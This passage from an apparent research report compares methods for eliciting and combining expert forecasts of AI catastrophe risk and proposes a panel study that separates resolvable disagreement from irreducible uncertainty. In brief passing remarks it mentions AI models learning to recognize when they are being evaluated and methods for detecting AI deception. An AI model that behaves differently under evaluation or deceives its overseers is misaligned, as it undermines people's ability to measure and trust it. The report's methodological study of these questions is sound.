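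Ranges are less helpful for making decisions. If a safeguard is worth buying when the risk is above 10%, a range of 15% to 40% justifies buying it and a range of 1% to 5% does not, but a range of 4% to 40% leaves the decision open. Ha-Duong notes that researchers have proposed several rules for such cases but have not agreed on one.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but considers averages misleading when uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Someone who must decide today whether to buy a safeguard still needs the average. The spread is useful for deciding whether to wait for better evidence.

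In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes measuring ignorance directly. For example, a die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. *Belief* in a star is the share of sides known to have one (1/6), and *plausibility* is the share that could have one (4/6). Someone judging only by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

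For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. The implied probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N). Lohn uses this formula to show that the skeptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could have the same C despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Implied probability |
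|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

On these invented figures, the groups would disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. As Lohn says, the only way to find out whether they actually do is to ask them. The table also shows a weakness of the method, because the 25% comes from dividing one tiny guess by another.

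Combining such answers brings back the problems of pooling. Take two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%, with a plausibility of 32%. All three calculations treat the experts as independent, so they would double-count evidence that both had read. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. The more useful proposal is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

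### Rewarding people for predicting one another

*Reciprocal scoring*, which the organizers of the 2022 persuasion tournament used for distant dates, pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. In a simple version, an organizer forms two groups that can't communicate and gives each person

penalty = (own forecast − other group's median)².

If a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and has the same evidence, her best guess at that group's median forecast is the probability she thinks the evidence supports. She loses money if she exaggerates or doesn't think carefully.

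Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on questions that would have known answers. People paid under this method were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method motivates effort on ordinary questions, but it can't show that two groups would be right about a catastrophe neither has any experience predicting.

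Reciprocal scoring can also reward shared error. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. If one of them had privately believed the chance was 20% but expected the other group's median to be 2.3%, she would have minimized her penalty by answering 2.3%, and the tournament would not have recorded her more accurate estimate.

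Private evidence is lost in the same way. Suppose everyone starts from a 10% prior, and one forecaster has seen a test result that raises her probability to 40%. If she knows that the other group hasn't seen it, she should answer 10%. The payments discourage her from revealing the information that pooling is supposed to collect. They can also make a panel look more united than it is, so a study of disagreement would need to ask separately for each person's own forecast.

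### The case for structured elicitation

Giving up numbers would not remove these difficulties, because people would still describe the risk in words. Morgan reports an exercise in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency scientific advisory committee assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude.

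Formal models also depend on judgment. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard. Two analyses of the risk from laboratory research on influenza used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Every source in the review that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

Beard and colleagues found no method that was best in every respect. They recommend much wider use of structured elicitation, such as the Delphi and IDEA procedures, because it brings in different kinds of knowledge and makes people give reasons. They consider AI a prime candidate because most estimates in the field come from unstructured surveys. They are much less supportive of weighting experts by past performance, since nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented catastrophes, and skill at short-range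 forecasts may not carry over. Later results from the persuasion tournament support their caution, as forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-run views.

In a published reply, the risk analyst Seth Baum observed that the easier a method is to use, the poorer its results tend to be. Beard and colleagues accepted this but answered that researchers could still make cheap improvements, such as stating their reasoning and their uncertainty. Baum also split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors:

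P(initial disaster) × P(collapse of civilization or worse, given that disaster).

The two factors may require different experts. AI researchers might know most about whether a system could cause a disaster, while people who study famines, epidemics and wars might know more about whether the survivors could recover. A single panel that forecasts only the final outcome would mix the two kinds of knowledge.

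Baum also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. If a safeguard is worth its price whenever the risk exceeds 1%, the forecasters at 4% and 40% will both recommend it, so nobody has to average their forecasts. If it is worth its price only above 10%, their disagreement matters, and the average of 22% would favor buying it. Before acting on that average, the buyer should know that it treats the two forecasters as equally credible and that the one at 4% would advise against the purchase.

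## How would a study of AI forecasts separate resolvable disagreement from irreducible uncertainty?

The closest existing work estimates how much AI helps cybercriminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-step method, developed at the research organization SaferAI. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into parts and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then pick a benchmark, ask experts what a given score would imply for each part, and combine the answers in a simulation. For example, an expert might estimate a criminal group's chance of producing working malware if a certain hacking puzzle were the hardest one its AI could solve. The experts give private estimates before and after a discussion, following the IDEA protocol.

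*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) piloted the idea in a two-hour online workshop. Seven of the 20 invited experts finished, and the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI and raised it to between 40% and 65% for an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles.

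They worked in two groups. One group reasoned that AI would supply skills many criminals lack, and the other that little can be learned from tidy puzzles about the messy work of building malware. On the fourth of the five puzzles, the first group's estimates ran from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. The second group went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. Estimates converged within each group, but the difference between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. This is only five people, but an organizer with a single group would have seen convergence and might have mistaken it for shared knowledge.

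*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of attack. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and each gave 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario in each of two rounds. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong, and the researchers did not score the experts on questions with known answers.

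The methodology paper mentions "simple calibration exercises" only as preparation for the experts, and it gives every expert equal weight. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends calibrated elicitation and lists it as a topic for future work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods without testing anyone's calibration. Participants thought few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and they were unsure whether superforecasters could replace such people on technical questions. They also left open how to validate a model of events that have never happened, though they suggested checking parts of it with experiments that compare what novices can do with and without AI.

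No published study appears to have applied full performance weighting to AI timelines or to the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting knowledge of AI against skill in forecasting.

### Can language models stand in for experts?

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the whole panel with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different expert, such as a malware analyst, and give estimates with reasons. Another copy summarizes the answers, and the five then revise their own.

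This study tested calibration by having the simulated experts predict how well an AI agent had scored on a hacking benchmark, given other agents' scores. With two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the other agents' average. However, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. These panels therefore gave good central estimates but not the good ranges that a study of disagreement also needs.

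Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in a question. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the ransom were far too low. The worksheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Organizers can also rerun a simulated panel with new evidence. Adding recent satellite observations to a rerun of the 2018 ice-sheet study lowered GPT-5.1's median forecasts by 11% to 28%.

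Disagreement among language-model personas is a poor substitute for disagreement among people. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average. Discussion cut this gap by four-fifths, to 0.5 points, even though the personas shared all of the model's training and so had almost no knowledge to pool. When different models used the same persona, their answers differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask language models to estimate the danger from systems like themselves, especially if more capable models learn to recognize when people are evaluating them.

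### Taking one panel through the steps

To separate the sources of disagreement, a study would have to combine methods that researchers have so far tested one or two at a time. Nobody appears to have run the full sequence, so the design described here is a proposal, and its panel is hypothetical.

Suppose organizers divide 320 experts into a worried camp and an unworried camp of 160 each, using answers to an earlier survey. If they used the experts' first answers in the study instead, the gap would shrink automatically, because people picked for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time. Each expert then privately states the chance of "an AI catastrophe this century". Using the geometric mean of each camp's odds, the worried camp averages 40% and the unworried camp 4%. Their odds differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings. Measuring the gap in doublings lets the organizers add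 up its parts.

To make the wording precise, the organizers now ask for the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity before 2100. They also have everyone classify a few borderline cases to check that they read the question the same way. The worried camp's estimate falls to 33%, because some members had been counting a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths. The unworried camp's estimate stays at 4%, so the two camps' odds now differ by a factor of 12. If the factor had stayed at 16, wording would not have been a cause of the disagreement. Some experts should also answer the vague question twice, since people may change their answers just because they have had time to think.

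To test for errors of judgment, the organizers ask everyone 60 calibration questions on a dozen subjects. They then set aside 40 people from each camp whose 90% ranges missed far too many answers. The remaining forecasters in the two camps average 29% and 5%, and the factor between their odds falls to 8, which suggests that errors of judgment had widened the gap. To check this, the analysts can remove 40 people from each camp at random, thousands of times. If the gap often shrinks as much as it did with the real screen, luck would be a sufficient explanation.

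Half of the remaining 240 people meet in groups of four, with two members from each camp. Every group receives the same file of evidence and argues over it in SSHAC's separate roles of advocate and evaluator, but members keep their probabilities private. The other half, the control group, see each camp's average forecast but get no evidence and have no discussion. Everyone then gives a new private forecast. In the discussion groups, the camps move to 25% and 6.5%, a factor of 4.8 in odds, while the gap in the control group stays at a factor of 8.

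The control group helps detect conformity by showing how far people move when they know where others stand but not why. This matters because people in a discussion can usually guess which side the others are on, even if nobody states a number. If the control group's gap had fallen to about 6.2, only half of the narrowing in the discussion groups could safely be credited to evidence. This test is strict because other people's forecasts are also evidence, so some of the control group's movement might be sensible. The organizers should also compare the discussion groups with one another. If the groups settle on different answers from the same file, as in the malware pilot, their members have probably persuaded one another rather than pooled what they know.

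The organizers can ask both camps for forecasts conditional on a finding that could settle part of the dispute, such as whether a method for detecting deception works on the most capable AI models of 2029. In this example, both camps consider success and failure equally likely. If the method works, the worried camp would go to 10% and the unworried camp to 5%. If it fails, they would go to 40% and 8%. The camps' odds would then differ by a factor of 2.1 if it works or 7.7 if it fails. The geometric mean of these factors is about 4, slightly below the current factor, so the finding should narrow the gap slightly, although there is an even chance that it will widen it. Each camp's two forecasts should average to its current one, as they do here, and a mismatch would suggest that people had not thought the condition through.

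**The study should ask what research could reveal by 2030.** A conditional forecast is useful only if the finding arrives in time. Researchers who could run the experiment should estimate its cost and the chance of a clear result by the end of 2030. The analysts should count the full expected narrowing of disagreement if a clear result is practically certain, but only half if its chance is 50%. Climate scientists have both overestimated and underestimated what research would achieve, so these estimates need checking too. The organizers should put the main question to the panel again in 2030. If the result has arrived and forecasts have not moved as predicted, this part of the disagreement was less resolvable than it looked.

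| Stage | Worried camp | Unworried camp | Factor between odds | Part of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 40% | 4% | 16 | |
| Precise question | 33% | 4% | 12 | Wording: 0.4 doublings |
| After the calibration screen | 29% | 5% | 8 | Error: 0.6 |
| After exchanging evidence | 25% | 6.5% | 4.8 | Information: 0.7 |
| After the 2030 finding | 10% or 40% | 5% or 8% | About 4 on average | Obtainable evidence: 0.3 |
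| Remainder | | | | 2.0 |

The remaining half of the original gap may come from different priors, evidence that people couldn't share or didn't trust, and findings that nobody thought to name. This half is an upper limit on the disagreement that will last beyond 2030, because the panel considered only one experiment.

The experts' own uncertainty needs to be measured separately from their disagreement. A forecast of 25% has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a forecast of 6.5% has 0.35. The finding would reduce these to 0.72 and 0.34 on average, removing about 11% of a typical worried expert's uncertainty and less than 1% of an unworried expert's. Even if the whole unworried camp moved to 25%, nearly nine-tenths of the panel's uncertainty about a catastrophe would remain after the experiment.

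### The split depends on the order

The share of disagreement attributed to each cause depends on which cause the organizers deal with first. If many of the people who misread the vague question also did badly on the calibration test, screening them out at the start would also remove much of the confusion about wording.

| Order | Factor between odds | Wording | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording first | 16 → 12 → 8 | 0.4 doublings | 0.6 doublings |
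| Error first | 16 → 9 → 8 | 0.2 doublings | 0.8 doublings |

Both orders remove one doubling in total, but the second gives wording less than half the credit. A standard solution is the *Shapley value*, which averages a cause's contribution over every possible order:

share of a cause = average over all orders of (gap just before removing it − gap just after).

This attributes 0.3 doublings to wording and 0.7 to error. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values in their nine cyberattack models to divide the added risk among causes such as more attackers and more successful attacks. The order in which causes are considered makes no difference there on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply, but it does matter for a panel, because causes of disagreement overlap.

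People can't unlearn evidence, so a single panel can't go through the steps in every order. Analysts can apply the calibration screen to any round of answers afterward, but to vary the order of the other steps they would need to assign different experts to different sequences. It would cost less to try the sequences on language models first, since each run can start with no memory of the previous one. That could reveal which steps overlap, though people might react differently. Without such tests, analysts should report the result for wording as a range from 0.2 to 0.4 doublings.

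### Size, cost and selection

The comparison with the control group determines how many people the study needs. Suppose individual forecasts shift between rounds for reasons unrelated to the discussion, with a standard deviation of one doubling. If n people from each camp discuss and n don't, the estimated effect of discussion on the gap between the camps has a standard error of √(4/n) doublings. With 60 people in each of the four groups, or 240 in total after the calibration screen, the standard error is 0.26 doublings, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 doublings. The ransomware study, with nine experts, was too small to detect such an effect, but LEAP, with 339, is about the right size.

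The study would take 5,760 hours of participants' time if each person spends 12 hours on the first forecasts and the calibration test, each discussion group member spends another 12, and each control group member spends another four. At $100 an hour, the rate in the malware pilot, that would cost about $580,000 before staff costs. Lorenz and Fritz put experts' usual fees at several hundred dollars an hour, and at $300 the total would be $1.7 million. A cheaper study could drop the conditional forecasts or use a standing panel whose members already have track records. Dropping the control group would save 1,920 hours, including its members' time on the calibration test, but researchers could then no longer tell whether forecasts converged because of shared evidence or conformity.

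How panelists are selected affects the result as much as how many there are. If the organizers recruit from the two extremes, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, the initial gap will be larger, and the disagreement left at the end may be too. The split then describes those two camps rather than the field. Since nobody knows how to weigh AI expertise against forecasting skill, the panel should include both AI experts and skilled forecasters, and the study should report their results separately. The panel also needs specialists in the ways a catastrophe might unfold, such as epidemics and cyberattacks. If only about one in five invitees accept, as in the ransomware study, the organizers should compare those who agree with those who decline, at least by profession and published views.

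Finally, the organizers should register their plan publicly before anyone makes a forecast. Many of the analysts' choices could enlarge or shrink a part of the gap, including the cut-off for the calibration screen, the order of the steps and how they define the camps. The plan should fix these choices, name the findings that the conditional forecasts will assume, and state what result would count against each explanation. Murray and colleagues intend to do something similar for their cyber models by registering predictions before experiments measure how much AI helps attackers. A panel on catastrophe could publish each camp's conditional forecasts now and compare them with that camp's actual forecasts in 2030.
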